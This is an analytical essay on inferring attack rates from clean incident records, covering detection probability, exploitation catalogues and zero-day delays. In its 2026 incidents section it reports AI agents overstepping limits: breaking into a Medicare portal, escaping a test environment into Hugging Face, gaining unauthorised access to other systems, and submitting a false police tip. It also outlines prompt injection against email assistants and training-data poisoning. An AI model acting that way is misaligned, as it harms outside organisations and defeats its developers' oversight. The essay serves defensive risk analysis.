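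The two accounts are closer than she suggests, since Feynman also wrote that officials had "fooled themselves". Her version is more worrying for other organisations, including the AI companies Rehberger had in mind when he borrowed her term. In it, people following the rules made the error, so a company that looks only for rule-breakers will miss this kind of error.

The safe flights also did little to make the shuttle safer. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA analysis of the whole programme, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell substantially only after the accidents exposed those causes.

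### Correcting for missed incidents

Nobody could overlook the loss of a shuttle, but people can overlook an attack on an AI system. If d is again the detection probability, the chance that a trial produces a known incident is p × d, and the bound becomes:

(1 − p × d)^n = 0.05, so p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d, or about 3/(n × d)

If 100 companies each run the same kind of AI agent for ten months, and none of them reports an attack, the record covers 1,000 system-months without an incident. If every attack would have been reported, the upper bound on the attack rate is 0.3 per cent per system per month. If only one attack in ten would have been reported, the upper bound is 3 per cent. Over a year, the lower rate gives any one system a 3.5 per cent chance of being attacked, and the higher rate gives it a 31 per cent chance. At the higher rate, attackers would have succeeded about 30 times during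 the ten months without anyone reporting it.

A short record with poor detection rules out nothing. With 20 system-months and a d of 0.1, the formula gives a bound above 100 per cent, so even an attack on every system every month would fit the record.

The correction also assumes that each attack has its own separate chance of being caught. Suppose all 100 companies use the same monitoring product, which has a 90 per cent chance of missing every attack of this kind and a 10 per cent chance of catching every one. The average detection probability is still 0.1. But the chance of a clean record is now at least 90 per cent however common the attacks are, so a clean record gives no upper bound on the attack rate, whether it covers 1,000 system-months or a million. A test attack that shows whether the monitor works would be far more informative.

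### Why attacks strain the model

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, specifies that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability. Surgical complications come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but attacks often don't.

An attacker who has found a way into an AI agent can wait to use it until more companies have installed the agent, or until a particular company connects it to its payment system. If the attacker waits, the months without incidents are a poor guide to the months that follow. Attackers also choose what to send. An assistant may handle a billion ordinary requests safely, but those requests are not a random sample of what an attacker would send, and an email that defeats the assistant may be unlike any of them.

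Copies of one model also tend to fail together, because a method that works on one copy will often work on the rest. If the main danger to the 100 companies is that somebody finds such a method, their 1,000 system-months amount to only ten months in which nobody found one. The upper bound on the chance of somebody finding one is then 26 per cent per month, not 0.3 per cent. EchoLeak was a flaw of this sort, because thousands of businesses were using the same hosted Copilot.

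The system also changes. Suppliers replace the underlying model, and owners give an agent new permissions, such as the power to send email as well as read it. A clean record from before the change covers a less dangerous system. Similarly, Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk could rise when NASA traded safety margin for performance. Challenger also took off at 36°F, after engineers had used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. The 24 safe flights were weak evidence about a launch that cold.

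The calculation is still useful. Dependence between trials usually makes the real uncertainty larger than the formula suggests, so a record too short to be reassuring under the formula's assumptions will rarely be reassuring without them. A low bound needs much more scrutiny, because it may come from counting the same trial many times.

### What to count as a trial

A company can make n almost as large as it likes by choosing a small unit. Suppose the 100 companies have 20,000 users between them, who send 50 million prompts over the ten months, and that the companies also know of 60 attempted attacks, all of which failed. (These numbers are invented, and the table assumes perfect detection.)

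| Unit | Number without a successful attack | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 50,000,000 | 6 in 100 million per prompt |
| User | 20,000 | 0.015% per user over ten months |
| Deployment | 1,000 system-months | 0.3% per system per month |
| Attempted attack | 60 | 4.9% per attempt |

All four figures allow for about three successful attacks in another period just like the last. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explain the rule of three by saying that after no events among n patients, three among another n would be quite possible. The figure per prompt looks far more reassuring than the others because its unit is smaller, but the smaller unit adds no information.

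The choice of unit matters when somebody applies the record to different conditions. If the number of prompts grows tenfold while the number of companies stays the same, a forecast per prompt allows for 30 successful attacks, while a forecast per deployment still allows for three. Prompts are a sensible unit for accidental failures, such as an assistant occasionally revealing a file it shouldn't, because more use brings more chances for this to happen. They are a poor unit for deliberate attacks because nearly all prompts come from people who aren't attacking anything.

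Counting users works for attacks that deceive one person at a time, provided that a successful attack on one user doesn't give access to colleagues' files. For an owner who wants to know how likely an attack is in the coming year, the best unit is usually months of deployment. The months should come from systems with similar permissions and data, and the count should restart after a major change. If many deployments share a model, the owner should also calculate the bound for the shared system, as was done for the 26 per cent figure above.

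Attempted attacks are the only one of these units that tests the defences directly. If all 60 attempts on a system failed, the true success rate could still be nearly 5 per cent, and at that rate an attacker who made 60 more independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from each failure. Most companies do not know how many attempts they have faced. If nobody has tried to attack an agent, its clean record does not show whether an attack would work, even after 50 million prompts.

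## Whether an attack would be noticed and reported

The value of a clean record depends heavily on the detection probability, d. An attack becomes a catalogued incident only if five things happen. The attack must leave a trace, such as a log entry or an unfamiliar file. Someone must notice the trace. An investigator must work out which flaw the attacker used. The victim or the investigator must tell the public. Finally, someone who keeps a catalogue must accept the case into it.

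### How small losses multiply

Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks and each step loses 30 per cent of the attacks that reach it. Then 700 attacks leave a usable trace, defenders notice 490 of them, and investigators trace 343 to the right flaw. The public hears of 240, and the catalogue lists 168. So d is 24 per cent for an analyst who reads every public report and 17 per cent for one who checks only the catalogue. The table gives results for other rates, which are also invented.

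| Share of attacks that pass each step | Share that reach the catalogue (d) | Posterior from a 20% prior if the catalogue lists nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 9% |
| 80% | 33% | 14% |
| 70% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% | 19% |

One weak step can lower d as much as several mediocre ones. If four of the steps each pass 95 per cent of attacks but defenders notice only one attack in five, d is 16 per cent. More detailed logs would barely raise d unless somebody also read them.

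Each percentage applies only to attacks that passed the earlier steps. Measuring each step separately across all attacks and multiplying the results would probably give too low a figure, because attacks that do obvious damage are easier to notice, trace and report.

The calculation also covers only a single attack, whereas an analyst usually wants to know whether anyone has exploited the flaw at all. If each attack has an independent 17 per cent chance of reaching the catalogue, the chance that at least one does is 84 per cent with ten victims but only 31 per cent with two. The absence of a catalogue entry is therefore decent evidence against mass exploitation, unless all the victims rely on the same monitoring product and it can't detect the attack. It is weak evidence against an attacker who picks one or two targets.

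### Zero-days that nobody had counted

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes an early attempt to measure what defenders miss. The study, which they had presented the year before, came from the research labs of the security firm Symantec and used file records from 11 million computers. Bilge and Dumitras started with flaws that already had CVE numbers and looked up the malicious programs Symantec had linked to each one. They then searched for those programs' digital fingerprints in 32 billion reports of files that customers had downloaded since February 2008. If a customer's machine had downloaded one of the programs before the flaw became public, they counted the flaw as a zero-day.

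The search found 18 zero-days that became public between 2008 and 2011. Security firms and bloggers had already recognised seven of them. Until the search, nobody was known to have exploited the other 11 before disclosure. On average, attackers had been using the 18 flaws for 312 days by the time they were disclosed. Attacks on 15 of the flaws had each reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines, which helps explain why they escaped attention.

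Seven of the 18 zero-days, about 39 per cent, had already been recognised. Even if the 18 were a random sample, so few cases would fit a chance of recognition anywhere from roughly 20 to 60 per cent. The sample was not random, however. Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-days for the same years, and the file search missed about eight known ones a year. It missed some attacks through web pages, attacks on a few chosen targets and exploits that were not programs. A malicious instruction in an email is not a program either, so this search could not have found one.

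The search also began with disclosed flaws that Symantec had connected to malware, so it could not reveal a flaw whose exploitation never came to light. Symantec already knew that malware used the 11 flaws, so their exploitation had not stayed hidden for good. The search found that the attacks had started before disclosure. On the day each flaw became public, an analyst could truthfully have said that there was no known exploitation, but would have been wrong to infer that there had been none.

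In 2016 Dave Aitel, the founder of the security firm Immunity, criticized the study on his mailing list. He wrote that nobody could remove the "massive observer bias" from data like Symantec's, and asked readers to imagine that the most widely used zero-day was in Symantec's own security product. He thought such data could support only the statement that "sometimes we get lucky and find an 0day". He also complained that the study confused malicious files with the flaws they exploit.

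The bias he describes is a good reason to distrust 39 per cent as a general detection rate. But it doesn't justify assuming that flaws with no reported attacks were never exploited, because an observer who can't see some attacks will undercount them. His complaint about files casts more doubt on the figure of 11. If Symantec had attached the wrong flaw to a malicious file, an early copy of that file would be mistaken for a zero-day attack.

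### What decoys see and catalogues list

Whether an analyst finds a flaw listed as exploited depends heavily on which catalogue they read. VulnCheck added 495 newly exploited flaws to its KEV list in the first half of 2026. It also runs decoys, which are real machines with vulnerable software. Garrity reports that attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against these decoys, and that only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list.

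CISA may have left out some of the other 49 deliberately, since its list covers only flaws that matter to the US government or to critical infrastructure. A third of VulnCheck's 495 were in content management systems, many in plugins for WordPress websites. CISA may add others later. VulnCheck sells information about exploitation, so it has an interest in showing that the free government list is incomplete. But whatever the reason for the gap, an analyst who checked only CISA's list would have found nothing about four out of five of these flaws while attackers were using them against VulnCheck's machines.

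Decoys also miss many attacks. VulnCheck learned of the other 434 exploited flaws, or 88 per cent, from other evidence. A decoy detects an attack only if the attacker comes across it and targets the software it runs. Seventy-nine organisations and researchers were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw. The WordPress security firm Patchstack was first for 70 flaws, VulnCheck for 37 and CISA for 19. An analyst who combines many of these reports will have a much higher d than one who relies on any single reporter.

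Twenty-eight of the 495 flaws were in AI products, and the decoys recorded attacks on ten of them, a larger share than for software in general. Intruders used two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, to steal login credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and try to reach other machines. Neither flaw was on CISA's list. Defenders can evidently monitor AI software on an internet server much as they monitor other server software. But decoys can't record an attack that emails hidden instructions to one company's assistant, because the attack never reaches them.

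### Estimating what the lists leave out

In May 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a proposal for estimating how many exploited flaws are missing from KEV lists. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, start from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model that gives every CVE a daily score. The score is the estimated probability that somebody will observe exploitation of the flaw in the next 30 days. They divide the time since a flaw's first score into 30-day windows and take the score from the first day of each, s₁ to sₜ. The probability that somebody has already observed exploitation is then:

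LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₜ)

The product is the chance that every window passed without observed exploitation. The calculation is the same as for the rule of three, except that the monthly chance can vary. If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score is reduced in proportion. In one example, a flaw in a WordPress plugin scored at most 16 per cent in each of 20 windows, and usually about 5 per cent, but the formula gives a 70 per cent chance that it had already been exploited.

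Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of flaws that attackers have already exploited. For the 66,125 flaws published between March 2023 and January 2025, the total is 1,006, or 1.5 per cent. For all 273,979 flaws, it is nearly 40,000, or 14.6 per cent, though Mell and Spring warn that the older scores are less accurate. CISA's list had 1,228 entries in December 2024.

CISA's list excludes many products on purpose, so the share of all exploited flaws it contains, about 3 per cent at face value, isn't a fair measure of its completeness. Mell and Spring advise counting only flaws within a list's scope. Stronger evidence of gaps is that several hundred flaws had an estimated probability of almost 1 of having been exploited, and many of them were missing from the lists that Mell and Spring tested. They conclude that KEV lists are not comprehensive, but they do not know their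 margin of error, because the exploitation data needed to check it is not public.

The formula's accuracy depends on the EPSS forecasts it uses. EPSS learns from the sensors of a small number of security companies, and it counts an attempted attack as exploitation even if the attempt fails. An attack that those sensors can't detect never raises a score. The formula can therefore point to exploitation that sensors probably detected but a catalogue left out, but it cannot correct for attacks that left no trace or that nobody noticed.

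Multiplying many EPSS scores also creates a problem, because months without an attack do not lower a flaw's score. EPSS's designers deliberately keep past exploitation out of the model's inputs. When they tried including it, the model learned to give very low scores to every flaw without observed exploitation, even though, they explain, their data can mark a flaw only as exploited or unknown.

Suppose the model gives 100 flaws a score of 5 per cent every month for 20 months, and attackers exploit the same five flaws each month. The scores are right on average, since five flaws in 100 are exploited every month. Yet the formula gives each flaw a 64 per cent chance of past exploitation, which produces an estimate of 64 exploited flaws when there are only five. Mell and Spring call their result a lower bound because a score is too low for a flaw that attackers have already used. That is true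 of the five exploited flaws, but the score is far too high for the other 95. Mell and Spring do list a mistaken assumption of independence as a possible source of error. Until someone tests the formula against real exploitation records, it is more useful for suggesting which missing flaws to investigate than for estimating how many are missing.

### Why attacks on AI are harder to see

The NIST formula requires a CVE number and sensors that recognise the attack, and both are often missing for attacks on AI assistants. Bilge and Dumitras could search old records because a copied program keeps the same fingerprint. Injected text is a few sentences mixed in with everything else the model reads in an email or on a web page, and it has no fixed fingerprint because an attacker can reword it for each victim. Researchers can scan public web pages for suspicious instructions, but not other people's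 mailboxes.

An attack through an AI assistant is also hard to notice because the assistant acts with valid credentials. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may be noticed because the login comes from an unfamiliar country or at an unusual hour. An assistant that obeys a hidden instruction opens a file that both it and the employee it works for are allowed to read, so the access log looks normal. If the assistant is also allowed to send messages or load web pages, it can send the stolen data out of the company without doing anything that looks unusual.

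Even when someone notices a data leak, the logs may omit what the model read. A company might record that its assistant opened an email and then requested a web address, but not keep the text of the email as the model received it. An investigator then can't tell whether the assistant followed an attacker's instruction or made a mistake. Trying to reproduce the event may not help, because a model can respond differently to the same text and the supplier may have since replaced the model.

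Poisoned training data is even harder to detect. An attacker who plants documents in a model's training data may be able to make the model misbehave only when a chosen phrase appears. Until then there is nothing to notice, so a year without reported attacks is no evidence either way.

The table compares an attack on widely used server software with an indirect prompt injection against a company's email assistant. The percentages are guesses meant only to show how the differences combine.

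| Step | Server software | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The attack leaves a usable trace | 95% | 60% |
| Someone notices | 70% | 30% |
| An investigator finds the flaw | 80% | 50% |
| The public hears of it | 70% | 40% |
| A catalogue lists it | 90% | 50% |
| All five (d for one attack) | 34% | 1.8% |

If an attacker hits ten victims separately, the chance that at least one case reaches the catalogue is 98 per cent for the server software and 17 per cent for the assistant. These figures rest on guesses, but d for the assistant stays below 10 per cent unless several of the guesses are much too low.

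A supplier that hosts an AI assistant for thousands of customers, such as Microsoft, could search all of their activity at once, if it keeps the right records and its contracts allow it. The table leaves out this advantage of hosted services. It could make d high for the supplier but leave it very low for everyone else, since outsiders learn only what the supplier publishes.

### Who reports AI incidents

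A person who notices an attack on an AI product may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36 per cent had no channel through which an outsider could report a vulnerability, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI security in their policies. The policies covered prompt injection less consistently than breaches of ordinary security goals, such as unauthorised access to data. These channels exist mainly for researchers who have found a flaw, but an outsider who saw signs of an attack would probably try them too.

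Several organisations catalogue AI incidents without requiring a CVE number. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from journalists, users and researchers, and editors review each one. Most of the incidents that Piao and colleagues examined from this database concerned harmful or misleading content, not technical attacks. People can see a chatbot's offensive answer and share a screenshot of it, but they can rarely do this when someone secretly steals files.

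The database also depends on media coverage. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined it with two similar collections in *Whose Risks Count?* and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. They caution that, because of this dependence, such databases miss incidents that nobody reported and contain too many involving large companies in English-speaking countries. The absence of an entry is therefore much weaker evidence that nothing happened at a small firm in Portugal than at Google.

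Companies rarely report these incidents in their own regulatory filings. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of the incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the company had reported the incident itself in only 33 cases. The rules require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so most of these omissions were probably legal, but they mean that an analyst is unlikely to learn of an AI attack from the victim's financial reports.

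### Two incidents from 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show when some of these steps happened. In each, an AI developer's own agent did something on an outside website that nobody had intended. The incidents are evidence about noticing and reporting, but since neither was a malicious attack, they don't show how often criminals exploit flaws in AI systems.

The more serious one involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation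 runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a flaw.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to tell the agency. The prime minister called the delay "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have responded better.

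The agency's own part of the timeline matters most for d. Services Australia began its investigation because of the email, and the published timeline shows nobody at the agency raising an alarm in the 83 days before that. A thief using the same flaw would not have sent such an email. However, OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, so there was less to notice than after a large theft.

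The other incident was almost harmless. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. That label had kept the false tip away from detectives, but it also gave nobody a reason to read it. No KEV list would include the case, because the form had worked as intended.

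Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour but does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are sensible, but a reader who runs a government website can't tell from the report whether their site was affected.

A developer can miss an incident even if it keeps its agents' transcripts. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this disclosure prompted the company to review its own tests, where it found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment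 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August. The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

The developers in all these cases had records of what their agents did and decided to tell the people affected. In a malicious attack, the attacker usually knows most about what happened and wants to keep it quiet. Extortion is an exception, because a gang that wants a ransom has to contact its victim. The lack of any known case is therefore better evidence that nobody has used an AI flaw for extortion than that nobody has used one to copy files.

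## How long exploitation takes to begin and to come to light

Some attacks are never reported publicly, and others are reported late. An analyst who finds no report of exploitation six months after a flaw is demonstrated therefore needs to know how long such reports usually take to appear.

### Two delays

The onset delay runs from the demonstration of a flaw to its first malicious use. It can last years if attackers have to work out their own version of the attack, or if nobody has yet installed a system worth attacking. The discovery delay runs from the first malicious use until the public learns of it.

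The public record looks the same during the onset delay and the discovery delay. A repair still prevents every attack if it is made during the onset delay, before exploitation begins. By the discovery delay, exploitation has begun but has not come to light, so a repair comes too late for some victims, and the owner also has to look for intruders who are already inside.

A discovery delay can end when the attackers contact their victims, as happened with Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package that companies use to run their operations. Charrier and colleagues report that criminals were exploiting a flaw in it by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch. They also found suspicious activity going back to 10 July. In late September, executives at many companies received emails alleging that the sender had stolen their data. The discovery delay was therefore at least seven weeks, and it might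 have been much longer if the criminals had not wanted money.

### Why new flaws look safer than they are

Suppose researchers published 1,000 flaws two years ago and another 1,000 last month, and attackers will eventually exploit 100 from each batch. If 81 of each 100 exploited flaws come to light as exploited within two years and 39 within a month, the known exploitation rate is 8.1 per cent for the older batch and 3.9 per cent for the newer one. The newer flaws look less than half as dangerous only because they have been observed for less time.

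The same effect distorts the trend in VulnCheck's catalogue. Garrity divides the number of flaws added to the catalogue in each half-year by the number of CVEs published in the same period. This ratio peaked at 2.7 per cent in late 2023 and fell to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. In that last half-year, new CVEs rose by 45 per cent but newly exploited flaws by only 10 per cent. A CVE counts towards the ratio as soon as it is published, but its exploitation may not count until years later, so a surge in publication lowers the ratio even if the new flaws are just as dangerous.

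The lag probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If about half of exploited flaws come to light in the half-year of their publication, a 45 per cent rise in CVEs should have produced about 22 per cent more exploited flaws, but the increase was 10 per cent. It is fairer to compare groups of flaws over the same length of time after publication. Garrity counted roughly 200 flaws that reached the catalogue within 31 days of publication, in line with his figures for 2024 and 2025, although the number of new CVEs had grown sharply. Attackers therefore seem to be quickly exploiting a smaller share of new flaws. As Garrity says, it is too early to know about flaws that take longer to be exploited.

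### Adding time to the calculation

Let p be the prior probability that attackers will ever exploit a flaw. Let F(t) be the share of eventually exploited flaws whose exploitation has begun, and has had time to surface, by time t. As before, d is the detection probability. If attackers do eventually exploit the flaw, the chance that the public knows by time t is d × F(t), so the chance of no known exploitation is 1 − d × F(t). If they never exploit it, and there are no false reports, the chance of no known exploitation is 1. Bayes' theorem then gives:

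Pr(ever exploited | none known by t) = p × (1 − d × F(t)) / (1 − p × d × F(t))

With a prior of 30 per cent, chosen only for illustration, attackers will eventually exploit 300 of 1,000 flaws. If detection is perfect and F is 0.5, the public knows that 150 of them have been exploited. Of the 850 flaws with no known exploitation, attackers will later exploit the other 150, or about 18 per cent. When F reaches 0.7, 790 flaws have no known exploitation, and attackers will later exploit 90 of them, or about 11 per cent.

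If d is only 0.2, the estimate falls from 30 per cent to 28 when F is 0.5, and to 27 when F is 0.7. In the last case, the public knows about the exploitation of 42 flaws but not of the other 258. Attackers have already used 168 of those 258 without anyone reporting it, and exploitation of the other 90 has not begun or has not had time to surface. Perfect detection would leave only the 90, so poor detection increases the remaining danger and means that most of it comes from flaws attackers have already used.

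### How quickly exploitation surfaces

VulnCheck's catalogue gives a rough estimate of F. For the 495 flaws added to it in the first half of 2026, Garrity measured the time from publication of the CVE to the earliest evidence of exploitation. The median was 80 days. The evidence dated from publication day or earlier for 23 per cent of the flaws, and from more than a year after publication for 148 flaws (30 per cent). The table applies these figures to the 30 per cent prior.

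| Time since publication | F(t) | Estimate if d = 1 | Estimate if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication day | 23% | 25% | 29% |
| 31 days | 39% | 21% | 28% |
| 80 days | 50% | 18% | 28% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% | 27% |
| 2 years | 81% | 7% | 26% |
| 4 years | 89% | 5% | 26% |

With perfect detection, the first year without known exploitation lowers the estimate much more than the next three. Four such years lower it by only four percentage points if detection is poor, and it would never fall below about 25 per cent, however many more passed.

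The formula can also give a forecast for a stated period. With perfect detection, 210 of the 1,000 flaws are reported as exploited by the end of the first year, and another 34 during the second. A flaw with no reported exploitation by the end of the first year therefore has about a 4 per cent chance of a first report in the second.

### What a sample of caught flaws leaves out

Garrity's sample includes only flaws whose exploitation somebody has noticed. If attackers who are never caught tend to start later, the true F is lower than the table suggests. They might instead start earlier, and nobody can tell which from the catalogue. The formula assumes that the chance of detection is unrelated to the delay, which is doubtful because a patient spy may both start late and be hard to catch.

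Rapid growth in the number of flaws makes delays look shorter. Suppose attacks on half of all exploited flaws are discovered in the year the flaw is published, and attacks on the other half in the next year. If attackers will exploit 100 of the flaws published last year and 200 of those published this year, the catalogue gains 50 of last year's flaws and 100 of this year's. Two-thirds of the new entries then have the shorter delay, although only half of all exploited flaws do. This could explain part of the fall in Garrity's median, which was 120 days in 2025. Attackers may also have become faster, or defenders may be noticing attacks sooner.

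New sensors can have the opposite effect. A decoy switched on in 2026 may record an attack on a 2019 flaw in its first week, even if criminals have been using the flaw for years. The entry would then show a seven-year delay, most of which was a delay in detecting the attacks.

Bilge and Dumitras dated attacks from old file records instead of waiting for a report, so their figures come closer to measuring only the delay before exploitation begins. Of the flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, 42 per cent appeared in Symantec's records within 30 days, compared with 20 per cent within 31 days in Garrity's VulnCheck sample. Late discovery may explain some of the difference, but the samples also differ. Bilge and Dumitras covered Windows software between 2008 and 2011, while a third of the flaws in Garrity's sample were in content management systems.

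For an AI assistant, it is even uncertain when to start counting the time without known exploitation. Researchers may demonstrate an attack on email assistants before many companies have connected an assistant to their mail. The absence of known attacks during that period is weak evidence about whether attackers will be interested later, so an analyst should start counting when there are targets worth attacking.

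### How an average delay can be negative

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reports a much shorter delay than VulnCheck does. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier figures of 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024.

The number can be negative because Mandiant counts from the release of a patch, so exploitation that begins 20 days before the patch counts as minus 20. The mean can be negative even if most exploitation begins after the patch. For example, if attackers start using nine flaws 25 days after their patches and a tenth flaw 295 days before its patch, the mean is minus seven days.

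However, attackers often start before the patch is released. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* covers Mandiant's analysis of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, of which 97 were zero-days. The mean time to exploit that year was still five days after the patch, so the mean is a poor guide to whether most flaws were exploited before or after it.

That analysis also shows how a short observation period misses slow cases. Attackers first used the other 41 flaws after a patch was available, and according to CPO Magazine, only two of those took more than six months. But Mandiant included only flaws disclosed in 2023 and published its results in October 2024, so no delay in the sample could be much longer than 21 months. Garrity included flaws of any age, and 18.6 per cent of them had a delay of more than two years.

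Means and medians also differ widely because a few slow cases pull the mean upwards. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of 5 days and a mean of 28.5 days for flaws to enter CISA's catalogue. An analyst needs the whole distribution to find F, since neither figure shows how many cases take more than a year.

### How long attackers stay hidden

Mandiant also measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone detects them. Kutscher reports a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. According to Help Net Security, organisations that detected the intruder themselves took about nine days, compared with 25 when an outsider told them.

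Dwell time is only part of the delay in discovering that a flaw has been exploited. The victim who detects an attack may not have been the first, and may take months to identify the flaw or never tell the public. Mandiant's sample also includes only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

By the time an attack is discovered, the evidence that would link it to a flaw may be gone. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intrusions that lasted 393 days on average, in which spies used a program called BRICKSTORM to get hidden access to network equipment. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. When such a company finds the intruder, it has usually lost the records of the break-in and can't tell how it happened. The flaw then still has no known exploitation, and waiting longer will not change that. In the formula, F keeps rising with time, but d is lower for every attack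 that outlasts the logs.

Google's revisions to its own counts show that some evidence of exploitation arrives late. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reported 97 zero-days for that year. A year later, *Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracked 75 actively exploited zero-day flaws* (Paganini, 2025) gave the total as 98, and Charrier and colleagues now put it at 100. The count for 2024 has gone from 75 to 78. These small changes suggest that most of the zero-days Google will ever identify from those years were known within a few months. But Google groups zero-days by year of disclosure, so a flaw that spies secretly used in 2023 and that became public in 2026 would not change the 2023 total.

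Older studies found that exploitation stayed secret for much longer. The zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras studied had been in use for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. They call these figures lower bounds, because their records could not show attacks before February 2008. After disclosure, the number of malicious files exploiting the flaws rose by as much as 100,000 times. Publication therefore brings more attacks, but it also makes exploitation easier to discover, because there are more attacks to notice and defenders know what to look for.

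In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the research organisation RAND studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. Their data, from a group they call BUSBY, covered more than 200 zero-day exploits (code that takes advantage of such flaws) dating from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that an exploit and its flaw last 6.9 years on average before becoming publicly known, with a quarter lasting less than 1.5 years and a quarter more than 9.5. More than half were still secret when the data ended, and averaging only those that had become public would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

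The 6.9 years measure how long a flaw stayed secret, not how long attacks on it went unnoticed, and the estimate doesn't show that anyone used the exploits against a victim. It is a poor guide to flaws that researchers have already published, but is more relevant to whether somebody knew of a flaw before the researchers did. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in BUSBY's stockpile. For a stockpile of 200, that is about 11 of the thousands of flaws that researchers publish each year, though other groups have stockpiles too. The data end in March 2016, long before AI tools began finding flaws in large numbers, so flaws probably don't stay secret as long now.

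### MD5 and Flame

The history of MD5 includes both a long onset delay and a long discovery delay. MD5 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. In a digital signature, the signer signs this fingerprint, not the whole file. If someone can make a harmless file and a malicious file with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the malicious one.

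Ron Rivest introduced MD5 in 1991, and researchers pointed out weaknesses in its design two years later. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced the first real collisions, pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash. The files in each pair could differ only in a stretch of random-looking data, so nobody had a convincing way to turn the method into an attack. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two colleagues removed this restriction with a method that let them choose a different beginning for each file.

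Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, then used the method against the system for verifying websites' identities. They asked a certification authority, an organisation that browsers trust to verify those identities, for an ordinary website certificate. They had designed the request so that the certificate would have the same fingerprint as a second one, which gave its holder the powers of a certification authority. When the authority signed the ordinary certificate, they copied the signature onto the second. With that certificate, they could have impersonated any secure website. They presented the result on 30 December 2008 but withheld the critical details to give certification authorities time to stop using MD5.

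Microsoft told certification authorities to stop signing with MD5 from 15 January 2009. Stevens and his colleagues published their code in June, believing that the danger had passed. But Microsoft had overlooked one of its own services, which issued certificates for software licences and still used MD5.

In May 2012, security researchers announced the discovery of Flame, a spying program that could record keystrokes, conversations and screen contents. Most of its known victims were in Iran. Its makers had obtained a certificate from the overlooked licensing service and used a collision to turn it into one that could sign software as Microsoft. This allowed Flame to spread to other computers on the same network disguised as a Windows update. Stevens, who analysed the attack at the Dutch research institute CWI, found that it used a previously unknown variant of his method. He thought Flame's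 makers might have been developing the variant before he published his code.

*Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* (Fillinger and Stevens, 2015) places the exploitation eight years after the first practical break of MD5. That figure runs from the first collisions in 2004 to the discovery of Flame in 2012, so it combines the delay before exploitation began with the delay before it came to light. Flame's makers apparently created their collision in February 2010, about 14 months after the forged certificate was demonstrated and 27 months before Flame's discovery was announced. Fillinger and Stevens suggest that Flame stayed hidden for so long partly because its operators chose each victim carefully.

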